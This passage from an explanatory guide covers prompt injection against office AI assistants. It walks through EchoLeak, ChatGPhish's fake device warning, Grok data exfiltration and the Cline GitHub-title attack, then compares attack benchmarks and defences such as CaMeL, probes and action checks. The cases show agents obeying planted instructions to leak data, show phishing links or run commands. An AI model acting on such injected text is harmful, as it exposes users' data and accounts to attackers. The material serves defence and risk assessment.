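Ravia also says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but it runs the service and is in the best position to know. Aim Security, which discovered EchoLeak, had the opposite interest because it was selling protection against this type of attack, and it knew of no victims either. So EchoLeak very probably harmed nobody. The title of Reddy and Gujral's study calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that Copilot was a real product in wide use, but readers could easily take it to mean that criminals had stolen something.

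Microsoft's fix closed the route that the researchers had used, but people have since found others. Microsoft's advisory *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later flaw in the same product that could also let an outsider obtain information. Microsoft had fixed that flaw by the time it published the advisory. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentioned another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which the assistant gave away a password. An organisation judging the risk of asking Copilot about its email should assume that the three conditions can still occur together, even though each known flaw gets repaired.

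### ChatGPhish and the false warning

A leak like EchoLeak needs private data, but a false warning can reach someone who has connected nothing to their assistant. The security company Permiso demonstrated this in May 2026 with a test described in *ChatGPhish*. A user opened a web page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. The page had an injected instruction near the bottom. ChatGPT summarised the page normally, then added a false warning that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to click.

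The summary was real, which made the notice more believable. ChatGPT displayed the link in the same style as the rest of its answer, with nothing to show that it came from the page. The researchers first used a project page on GitHub, then got the same result with an ordinary web page of their own. They stress that Firefox was not at fault, because it only passed the page to ChatGPT.

In another version, the answer contained a QR code. Someone who scans it with a phone loses the protections of their work computer, including the filters that block known bad sites and the password manager that won't fill in a password on the wrong site. Office workers have learned to hover over a link to see where it goes, but they can't do that with a QR code.

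ChatGPT also loaded images from the attacker's server automatically, which revealed the user's internet address, browser type and the exact time of the answer to the attacker. This leak is small compared with EchoLeak, but Permiso notes that it could confirm that a particular target had read a particular page, which would help in planning a further attack.

Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April through the company's reporting programme, which replied that the report lacked the detail needed to reproduce it. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May. The programme first classed this as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that somebody else had found the same weakness first. Permiso published on 29 May, and its timeline records no fix. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the attack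 does not break into ChatGPT itself. The user's account is at risk only if the user believes the notice.

### Demonstrations, attempts and confirmed harm

In both EchoLeak and ChatGPhish, researchers demonstrated what an attacker could do. Most press coverage of prompt injection is about such demonstrations. A demonstration is good evidence that an attack is possible, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how often criminals use the attack.

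Demonstrated attacks matter more to users when the flaw is still open. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the public heard of it, but SC Media reported on 20 August 2026 that a researcher at the company Adversa had found a way to make Grok, xAI's assistant, send users' chats and other personal information to an outsider. The attack began when the user asked for a summary of a web page. A warning had gone out in June, but the attack still worked two months later.

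The phishing emails that Barracuda found show that criminals do make real attempts. Google's study of public web pages also found a small number of instructions meant to make an AI send data, including one to email a computer's password file. An ordinary chat assistant has no access to such a file, so that instruction could work only on an agent with wide permissions. Google, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, says it saw few advanced attacks and concludes that attackers had "not productionized this research at scale". The study did not cover social media, and a search of web pages can't find attacks sent by email.

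Reports of actual losses need careful reading. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on malicious websites. Its summary mentions "financial losses" but gives no victim or amount, and is labelled as AI-written. The websites may well have contained instructions to make payments, but the summary is weak evidence that any agent paid.

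#### The Cline incident

One of the best-documented cases of harm to an organisation happened in February 2026 to Cline, which makes an AI tool for programmers. Cline used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to sort fault reports on GitHub, where anyone could post one. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) passes on an account in which the attacker put an injected instruction in the title of a report and the agent carried it out.

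According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), the attacker then reportedly combined the prompt injection with a more conventional attack on the system that Cline used to build its software, and so got the credentials for publishing new versions. At 3.26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used them to release an altered version of Cline's program. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking for it.

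Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms the stolen credentials and the false release. Cline published a corrected version and cancelled the credentials by 11.23 a.m., about eight hours after the false release. In that time people downloaded the altered version roughly 4,000 times. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, the rest of the release was identical to the previous version, and Cline found no evidence that the attacker had reached users' data. The headline about 4,000 compromised machines therefore sounds worse than what happened. The attack still did real harm, because it caused thousands of unwanted installations of an agent with full access to the computer, and Cline lost control of its own product for a morning. An attacker who wanted to do damage could have chosen a much more harmful program.

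Many offices have something like Cline's sorting agent, even though few publish software. For example, an assistant that files messages from a public enquiries address automatically reads whatever strangers send, and it may have permissions that nobody has reviewed since it was set up.

#### Why the confirmed record is short

Few confirmed cases could mean that attacks rarely succeed or that victims rarely notice them. In the Cline case, a security company's monitoring system flagged the false release 14 minutes after it appeared, because software packages are public and several firms watch them. Nobody outside the organisation watches an employee's private chat, and the victim of a leak like EchoLeak might have seen only a broken image. A distorted answer is even harder to detect, because the user would have to know what the answer would have been without the attack.

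For these reasons, nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that a given office will suffer a successful attack this year. It is much easier to work out what an attack could do in a particular task.

### Four tasks compared

Ines applied the three conditions to four tasks from an ordinary week. In the last column, she wrote the worst result she thought likely if the assistant followed an injected instruction.

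| Task | Private data | Outside material | Way out | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a public report in a new chat, with no connectors | No | Yes | Perhaps, but with almost nothing to send | A distorted summary, or a false warning with a link |
| Summarising today's email | Yes | Yes | Assume yes | A data leak; also an unwanted action if the assistant can send or delete messages |
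| Comparing suppliers with a browser agent logged in to company systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | An unwanted order or payment change, and a leak of contract prices |
| Drafting from internal files only | Yes | No, if trusted colleagues wrote everything in them | Perhaps | An ordinary mistake, with no attacker involved |

The public report is safe to summarise this way as long as the chat contains none of her employer's information. After reading the summary, Ines might attach the department's budget to ask what the report means for her own hospitals. The first column would then change to "Yes", and if the assistant can also search the web or load images, all three conditions are met. Saved memory can have the same effect if it contains confidential details about her work.

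For the email summary, she first wrote "No" under "Way out" because her assistant isn't allowed to send messages. But Copilot couldn't send email by itself in the EchoLeak attack either. "Assume yes" is the sensible entry unless the IT department can say exactly how the product handles links, images and web requests. Even with every way out closed, a stranger's email could lead the assistant to put a false task at the top of her summary.

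The supplier comparison is the most dangerous of the four tasks. The agent reads pages written by suppliers and other sellers while logged in to systems that contain rivals' prices and can place orders. It can send data out by filling in forms or through the web addresses it requests when it opens pages. It can also do harm without leaking anything, for example by changing the account number used to pay a supplier. If that supplier invoices £40,000 a month and complains only after two missed payments, the change would have cost £80,000. The risk comes mostly from reading outside pages and having access to the purchasing systems in the same session. An agent that reads the suppliers' websites while logged out of everything has no contract prices to leak and cannot place orders. Ines can copy its shortlist into the purchasing system herself, though she would still need to check it for bias.

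When an assistant drafts from internal files, it has no injected instruction to follow if outsiders have written none of the text. This is true however sensitive the files are, although people often assume that this task is the riskiest of the four because it involves the most confidential material. The entry depends on the word "only". The drive that Ines's assistant searches also holds the suppliers' bids, so her entry under "Outside material" should be "Yes" unless she can limit the search to files she has chosen.

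## How well current assistants resist attack

Ines's table shows what could happen if her assistant followed an injected instruction, but not how often that would happen. Published figures for how often assistants follow such instructions vary enormously. AI companies test their models before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 included a test in which none of 1,290 attacks succeeded. Less than six weeks later, the company's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Fable 5.1, included a test in which 91% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. Both results are probably right. The agent was doing different work in the two tests, with different protections, against attackers of very different strength.

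### What providers do to stop attacks

Providers train their models to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against attacks generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The training strengthens the model's resistance to these attacks while preserving its ability to finish the user's task. It makes a model better at resisting the kinds of attack used in training, but doesn't guarantee that the model will resist new kinds.

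Many products also have a filter, a separate program that inspects material before the model acts on it. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, check whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Filters can miss attacks, as Microsoft's did with the EchoLeak email. But a filter strict enough to stop every attack would also stop a lot of legitimate mail, because ordinary business email is full of instructions. "Please forward this to accounts", for example, may be a real request or an attack.

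Marking outside material helps the model tell it apart from the user's request. A product can put labels around the material or alter the text itself. Microsoft's "spotlighting" technique, for example, can put a special character between all the words of an email, so that every part of it looks different from what the user typed. But the model still has the attacker's words in its context and may follow them anyway.

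The provider can also check what the agent is about to do. Anthropic offers a setting called auto mode, which combines the probes with a second program that blocks actions it judges dangerous. An attack then has to get past one check on the way in and another on the way out. If each check missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, one attack in a hundred would get past both. Anthropic describes the two checks as failing independently. That is plausible for many attacks, but one that closely resembles routine office work could be hard for both to spot. Checking actions also doesn't prevent a distorted summary, because the assistant takes no action that the program could block.

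*The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that attackers have beaten many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Some researchers have stopped relying on the model to recognise attacks. They design the software around it to limit what a successful attack can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such system, CaMeL. Suppose Ines asked CaMeL to find this month's invoice from a glove supplier and email the total to her manager.

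1. One model sees her request and none of her email. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the total, send it to the manager.
2. Another model reads the invoice. It has no tools, so all it can do is return the total.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and before each action it checks whether the rules allow that information to go to that recipient.

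If the invoice contained an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the instruction would not change the program's steps, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the total is right. The attacker can still trick the model that reads the invoice into returning a false figure, which the software will then send to the manager. The design also suits only tasks that the user can specify in advance, which excludes requests like "Deal with whatever this email asks for." And somebody has to write the rules about which information may go where.

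*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read outside material, nothing in that material should be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. In one design, a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a fixed type of answer, such as a number or a yes or no. If Ines checked 30 invoices this way, an injected instruction in one of them could falsify that invoice's entry but not the other 29.

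These protective designs make a tool less flexible. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, which fits the NCSC's view that there may be no complete fix. A tool that only extracts totals from invoices can be much safer than an assistant that attempts any task. Users can't add such a design to a finished product, but buyers can ask whether it has one.

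### Gray Swan's benchmark

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan built the benchmark with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It held public competitions in which people wrote injected instructions to make agents do serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. It then kept the attacks that worked on several models and tried them on others. These attacks are far more skilful than most of the instructions on real web pages, which models seldom obeyed.

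The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic reports that the chance within 15 attempts was 5.5% for its previous model, Opus 4.8, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from any other company. Anthropic switched off its extra safeguards for the test, so a finished product should resist attacks better than the model alone.

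By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic reported 4.8% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, more than double the July figure. The harder test is probably the main reason, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse, going from 20.0% in July to 27.0%. But Anthropic's September tests were also the first to include handovers to an older model, which its products make when a safety filter suspects that a request involves hacking or biology.

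Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate that Anthropic reported in September, averaging 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used other tools. The 4.1% is therefore more relevant to someone whose agent clicks through websites. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's replacement on 9 November, and these results don't automatically apply to the new version.

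OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, on almost the same set of attacks. That is much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0%, but still well above Fable 5.1's rate. The comparison with Fable 5.1 isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection.

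None of these figures includes attacks that only distort an assistant's answer. Gray Swan's benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the agent does something harmful, so an assistant could score well and still recommend a candidate because of hidden text in their CV.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low rate for one attempt can become a high rate for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

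1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that a single attempt fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one works. If *p* is 0.5%, each attempt fails 99.5% of the time, and the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 5% after ten attempts, 22% after 50 and 63% after 200.

"Independent" means that knowing the result of one attempt doesn't help you predict the next, as with coin tosses. Real attacks often aren't independent. VentureBeat reported results from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula gives an 86% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and near certainty after 200, but the measured figure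 after 200 was 78.6%.

The formula fails here because 17.8% is an average over scenarios that were not equally difficult. If an attack always works in two of ten scenarios and never works in the other eight, it succeeds in 20% of scenarios whether the attacker tries once or 200 times. Something similar probably happened with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's later tests of this kind use 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. If the February test also had 14, the model resisted every attempt in three of them.

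The formula can also be nearly right for a few attempts and badly wrong for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a still older model, against a "very strong" attack from Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the risk in these cases. But it can underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. A measured result for a stated number of attempts is therefore better than any calculation from a single-attempt rate.

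An attacker can send the same email to a thousand people. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 63% chance of fooling at least one assistant, although each user's risk would be very small. But if everyone in the organisation uses the same assistant, the results won't be independent. An email that works on one employee's assistant may well work on most of the others, so the organisation could go for months without trouble and then have many successful attacks in one morning.

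### Attackers that practise

Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks through practice. In July, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5 with no safeguards on. It succeeded in 0.56% of those attempts.

Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on a wider range of attacks. In September, this version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Some requests had gone to the older model, but Anthropic confirms that attacks also worked on Opus 5 itself. Switching on the probes cut the success rate to 18.21%, though at least one attempt still succeeded in every scenario. A newer model isn't always safer. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 before Opus 5, yet attacks on it succeeded only 19.47%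 of the time without probes.

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful stress test, not a picture of expected attacks. Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim's system works and risks detection with each attempt. These differences are a fair reason not to treat 91% as anyone's daily risk, but they are less reassuring for a popular product, which criminals can buy and practise on. July's low figure was partly due to a weaker attacker, and the size of that effect couldn't be known until a stronger one was tested.

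Anthropic tested how well Opus 5 resists prompt injection when browsing in Claude Cowork, one of its products for office work. The test covered 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, all of them in 11 scenarios. With auto mode on, none succeeded, which explains the headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers.

Zero successes in a test doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If an attacker could beat auto mode in 2% of scenarios like these, a test of 129 would have about a 7% chance of finding no successes. In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 110 scenarios, and again no attack beat Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 in auto mode. One attack beat the older Fable 5 after a handover to Opus 4.8. The attackers had developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, so they had not practised on the models or protections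 they failed to beat. Someone who could practise against auto mode might do better. These results support using auto mode for browsing, but they can't rule out a successful attack.

### FrontierBreach and office tasks

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, tests models on professional tasks from GDPval, a collection that OpenAI assembled from real occupations. It adds injected instructions based on attacks that PromptArmor's researchers have discovered. One task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attacker aims to cause serious harm, such as a data leak or ransomware (software that locks the victim's files and demands payment).

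| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ± 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ± 5.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ± 4.0 |

The margins are wide because the test is fairly small. All the published percentages fit 210 results per model, so Carbon's 2.4% would be five successful attacks and Astra's 7.6% would be sixteen. The ranges for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap a good deal, so their order could be due to chance. The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is probably real, and the gap between the two versions of Grok certainly is. An office that had put off updating from Grok 4.5 to 4.7 would have been using a model that failed nearly three times as often.

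Three models have results on both FrontierBreach and the enlarged version of Gray Swan's benchmark:

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than Opus 5 and Astra on both tests. Opus 5 did better than Astra on one test and worse on the other, but the difference between them on FrontierBreach is within the margin of error. A buyer could reasonably avoid Sol on this evidence but would have little basis for choosing between the other two.

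The two sets of tests differ in ways that could explain the different figures. Gray Swan's attacks came from people competing against earlier models, and its benchmark includes a lot of coding. PromptArmor wrote newer attacks and hid them in long office tasks with much more material to work through. A model might have learned to resist one style of attack and not the other. How much a model reasons before it acts can also matter. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, while Gray Swan's tests used extended reasoning. In one of Anthropic's computer-use tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off.

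The two tests may also count success differently. Gray Swan's 15-attempt figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The note under PromptArmor's chart reads "k=5", which could mean that a model failed if any of five attempts worked, or that PromptArmor averaged five runs. The difference is large, because a 10% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is only about 2% per attempt.

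PromptArmor sells AI risk services, so it benefits when AI models look risky. It also promotes FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates of any benchmark on leading models. Model providers benefit when their models look safe, and they choose which of their tests to publish. PromptArmor had reason to look for attacks that work, but these interests don't make either side's figures false. FrontierBreach's tasks make it more relevant to office staff than Gray Swan's benchmark, which has the advantage that several companies and two governments contributed to it.

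### Questions to ask about any figure

A vendor may give a single percentage for how well its model resists attack. For example, OpenAI reports that in its own test GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. Such figures count the attacks that failed, so 0.21% succeeded.

The 99.79% figure is for a model, but an office buys a product that contains a model, possibly a different version and possibly with access to a mailbox. Staff may not be able to tell from the product's name which model is running. In Anthropic's September browsing test, Fable 5.1 had 29 failures without safeguards. In 20 of them, the session had switched to Opus 4.8, although only 11% of all attempts involved that switch.

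**Which safeguards were on, and will ours be?** OpenAI says Astra's safeguards were on for Gray Swan's test but doesn't say whether they were on for its own. Claude's perfect browsing score applies only to auto mode. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, but it checks outgoing actions only if the user has turned on auto mode. If a vendor quotes a result with every protection on, the buyer should find out whether they are on by default and whether staff can switch them off.

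**Test results depend partly on how many attempts the attacker gets.** OpenAI's 99.79% figure is an average over single responses. On Gray Swan's attacks, the same model had an 8.5% failure rate within 15 attempts. The attacks were also different, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the first figure would think the model much more resistant to attack.

**Did the attacker adapt to this product?** OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and also used GPT-Red to generate the test, so Astra's high score may partly reflect practice against the same kind of attack. A vendor should be able to say whether the attackers could study the finished product and revise their attacks, or only replayed a list of old ones.

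If a vendor can't answer these questions, Ines should leave its percentage out of her decision and rely on her four-task table instead.

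## Setting up the assistant before it reads outside material

Comparing suppliers with a logged-in agent ranked as the most dangerous of Ines's four tasks, mainly because of access she can remove before the agent opens its first page. Settings can limit what the agent is able to reach if it follows an instruction injected into a supplier's document, though no setting makes the document itself trustworthy.

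### How much access a stranger's text should have

An assistant should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. David C takes this rule from Willison and Bista, and it is a good standard for deciding how much access to remove. Privileges are everything the assistant can do, including what it can read. So before the assistant reads someone's text, the user should ask what the organisation would let that person do directly.

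A stranger can write to Ines and read the hospital group's public website, but can't search her mailbox, open the shared drive or send email in her name. Under the rule, an assistant reading the stranger's message can't do those things either. It can still tell Ines what the message says, translate it, or draft a reply from the message and public information. The draft can't reveal a rival's price because the assistant never had access to it.

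The rule is less restrictive than it seems. For example, an assistant that sorts messages sent to a public enquiries address can choose each message's topic without giving an attacker any new ability, if the organisation's web form already lets strangers pick a topic from a menu. But letting the assistant look up customer records to write fuller answers could give an attacker access to records that strangers can't open.

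The rule is harder to follow for a whole inbox. "Summarise today's email" puts messages from strangers and from the finance director into one context, so the assistant should have only a stranger's privileges, which don't include reading the finance director's mail. To follow the rule strictly, the product would have to read each outsider's message in a separate context and pass only a short result to the summary. Ines can't build that, but she can ask for a summary of messages from colleagues and read the others herself, or give them to the assistant one at a time. This still isn't completely safe. The email that Barracuda analysed had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, so a filter for internal mail might have let it through.

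The rule doesn't stop an assistant from passing on lies. Anyone can write to Ines saying that her account is about to expire, and an assistant with no privileges could still repeat the claim in a summary as if it were true.

### Seven choices, in the order they come up

| Choice | Harm it limits | What it costs | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tool, not a personal account | Leaks that the employer can't see or investigate | Perhaps a less familiar or less capable tool | IT approves tools; the user decides whether to stick to them |
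| Only the connectors the task needs | Data leaks and unwanted actions | Attaching files by hand | IT decides what is available; users can often disconnect their own |
| Agent logged out of websites | Leaks from the user's accounts, and actions in them | No pages that need a login | The user, on the sites IT allows |
| Read-only access | Unwanted actions | The user sends, saves and orders things personally | IT for each connector; the user for each task, in some products |
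| New conversation for outside material | Leaks of whatever the old conversation contained | Explaining the background again | The user |
| Memory off | Lasting changes to later answers | Repeating preferences | The user, and sometimes IT |
| Narrow request | Unwanted actions | More thought beforehand, and sometimes several requests | The user |

#### The account and its connectors

Many people choose which assistant to use without thinking about it, by opening the one they use at home. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. When asked why, 41% said they were used to the tools in their private lives, and 28% said their employer offered no approved tool. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it has a reason to publicise the problem. Still, the 28%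 can't follow advice to use an approved tool until their employer provides one.

An approved assistant lets the employer set limits in advance and investigate afterwards, though it may contain the same model as a personal one and be just as easy to fool. Microsoft, for example, logs every web query that Copilot sends and lets investigators trace it to the original request. Administrators can also decide which users may search the web through Copilot. If an attack leaks a client's data through an employee's personal account, the employer may never find out.

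The usual mistake with connectors is to leave on every one that might be useful one day. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies co-wrote, gives two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews these permissions only once, when it introduces the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments, but the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

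A read-only connector still carries risk, though people often think it is harmless. A read-only link to a mailbox gives the assistant both private data and text from strangers, which are two of the three conditions for a leak. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for administrators and users, classes reading through a trusted app as medium risk for this reason. It classes writing as high risk if an outsider might be able to see the result. For example, an assistant that adds comments to a page shared with suppliers can send them information without sending an email.

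Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* suggests giving the assistant a dedicated working folder instead of access to everything, and backing up anything important. Ines could spend a few minutes each week copying the bids she needs into such a folder. An injected instruction could then reach a dozen files instead of the whole drive.

Ines's 7.30 briefing needs separate treatment because nobody is watching when it runs. Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that open sensitive files or send messages. She could keep the briefing but let the assistant read only her calendar when preparing it. A hostile invitation could still distort the briefing, but it could expose only her appointments.

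#### Browsing and acting

An agent working in the user's browser can often use whatever the user is logged in to. OpenAI recommends its browser's logged-out mode for research that doesn't require signing in. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* suggests a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. A profile is a second copy of the browser with its own logins, and it takes a few minutes to create. Claude also takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, so a salary table left open in one of them can end up in the conversation.

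Some work does need a login, such as checking an order on a supplier's portal. The IT department may be able to create an account that can view orders but not place them. The agent can then check the order without getting the rest of Ines's permissions.

Limiting which websites the agent visits also helps. Microsoft's Edge browser starts with a list of sites that Microsoft has chosen. Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) describes a Strict Mode in which the user approves every site instead. This gives the user more control but interrupts them more often, and it relies on them knowing enough about each site to judge it.

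Users should also check what a setting covers. Claude Cowork has a setting for which internet addresses Claude's code can contact. According to Anthropic, it doesn't apply to web search, fetching web pages, connectors or the Chrome extension, so setting it to none doesn't take the assistant offline, though a user might reasonably assume it does. The organisation's administrators have to switch some of those features off separately.

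Anthropic divides an assistant's tools into read tools, such as opening an inbox, and write tools, such as deleting a file or clicking on the screen. Removing the write tools prevents most unwanted actions, but an attack can still change the assistant's answer. The recruiter's tool took no action beyond giving its answer, and the candidate still got what they wanted. Anthropic therefore understates the risk of read-only assistants when it states that an attack succeeds only if the assistant can both read outside material and take actions that could harm the user.

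Read-only access doesn't stop every leak either, because loading a web page or an image can carry data out. Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT is meant to close those routes. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT fetching images from the web, and disables agent mode and deep research. Someone who mostly drafts and summarises might hardly notice, but a market researcher would lose much of what they use ChatGPT for. Individuals with eligible accounts can turn it on in the security settings and turn it off for a single chat. In an employer-managed workspace, an administrator assigns it and also has to review the connected apps, because Lockdown Mode doesn't switch them all off there.

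It does not change memory or file uploads. OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still produce a wrong answer.

#### The conversation, the memory and the request

Starting a new conversation is the easiest protection on the list. People should start one before giving the assistant outside material, to leave behind confidential attachments such as a salary review. They should start another before going back to confidential work, to leave behind any instructions injected through a web page. But the assistant will still have access to a connected mailbox and to anything saved in its memory.

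Memory needs to be off before the assistant reads the material, because an injected instruction can save a note while it reads. Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies in 14 industries planting notes through summary buttons. Microsoft also warns that people can be tricked into pasting in a request that alters the memory, which is a reason to read prompts from the internet before trying them. Users who rely on memory may not have to give it up. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes projects that each have their own files, instructions and memory. A project used only for suppliers' documents should keep a planted note away from other work, though the note could still affect the next supplier comparison.

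The last part of the setup is the wording of the request. OpenAI's example of a bad request is "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Almost any instruction in an email could then count as part of the job. Similarly, the two assistants in Howard's quiz experiment solved the hidden sixth problem because they had been asked for a complete answer sheet.

A narrow request also makes some of the provider's protections work better. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the program that checks the agent's actions compares each one with what the user originally asked for and blocks any that don't match. If Ines asks for "the unit price, minimum order and delivery time in this bid, with page numbers", sending an email clearly doesn't match, but it might if she asks the agent to "sort out the glove contract".

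The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend adding explicit "do-not-do" rules. A rule such as "Do not contact the supplier" is worth including, but the model may fail to follow it, like any other instruction. If the assistant has no permission to send email, it can't email the supplier even if the model ignores the rule.

### Common advice and how well it works

Magazines and newsletters now offer readers their own precautions against prompt injection. Some of these would make a user feel safer than they are.

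One option is to tell the assistant to ignore any instructions in the file. *Claude's Chrome Extension Gave Me a Performance Review*, by techtiff, offers wording for this, including a request to check with the user before following instructions from a website. This may help a little, because David C reports that marking outside text as data makes attacks harder, and a user's warning is a weak version of that. But the warning depends on the model recognising the injected instruction, which it fails to do in a successful attack. Goodside's warning to GPT-3 failed in 2022, and although current models are far better, good tests of users' own warnings are hard to find. A warning alone is not enough reason to connect a mailbox.

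The same newsletter suggests announcing "a new task session" and telling the assistant to disregard instructions from earlier tasks. This gives false reassurance, because the earlier material is still in the context. Opening a new conversation would have removed it.

Tom's Guide's *Stop letting AI 'read' for you* (2026) recommends copying a document's text into a fresh chat instead of uploading the file, and claims that this breaks the link to hidden instructions. The fresh chat helps, for the reasons above, but copying the text often doesn't, because selecting a whole page can pick up white or tiny text, and copying from a PDF takes words from the text layer. Plain text may even make things worse, since models in Khodayari and Acharya's tests obeyed injected instructions more often without the page's structure.

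Copying only the paragraphs that matter is better than giving the assistant the whole document, because it leaves out most of the outside material. Pasting them into a plain text editor first is better still, because the editor shows all text in one colour and size. This makes white text visible, but characters that no font displays will stay hidden.

Converting the document to an image removes some attacks. A screenshot of Howard's second quiz would have shown only five problems, because the sixth was never on the displayed page. Conversion also removes comments, document properties and invisible characters. Saving the file as another PDF may not remove hidden text, because the new PDF can keep the old text layer. An image still contains any instruction that was visible on the page, and perhaps lettering too faint for a person to notice. Anthropic uses filters to look for attacks in manipulated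 images, so the company evidently doesn't regard images as safe. The assistant may also misread small figures. Conversion is a reasonable precaution for a two-page letter from an unknown sender, but for a 60-page bid full of prices it could introduce more errors than it prevents.

The IT department can do the same job better. Barracuda recommends that organisations strip hidden elements and invisible characters from material before it reaches an AI system, according to Mascellino. Staff then don't need to take screenshots, and the text stays searchable.

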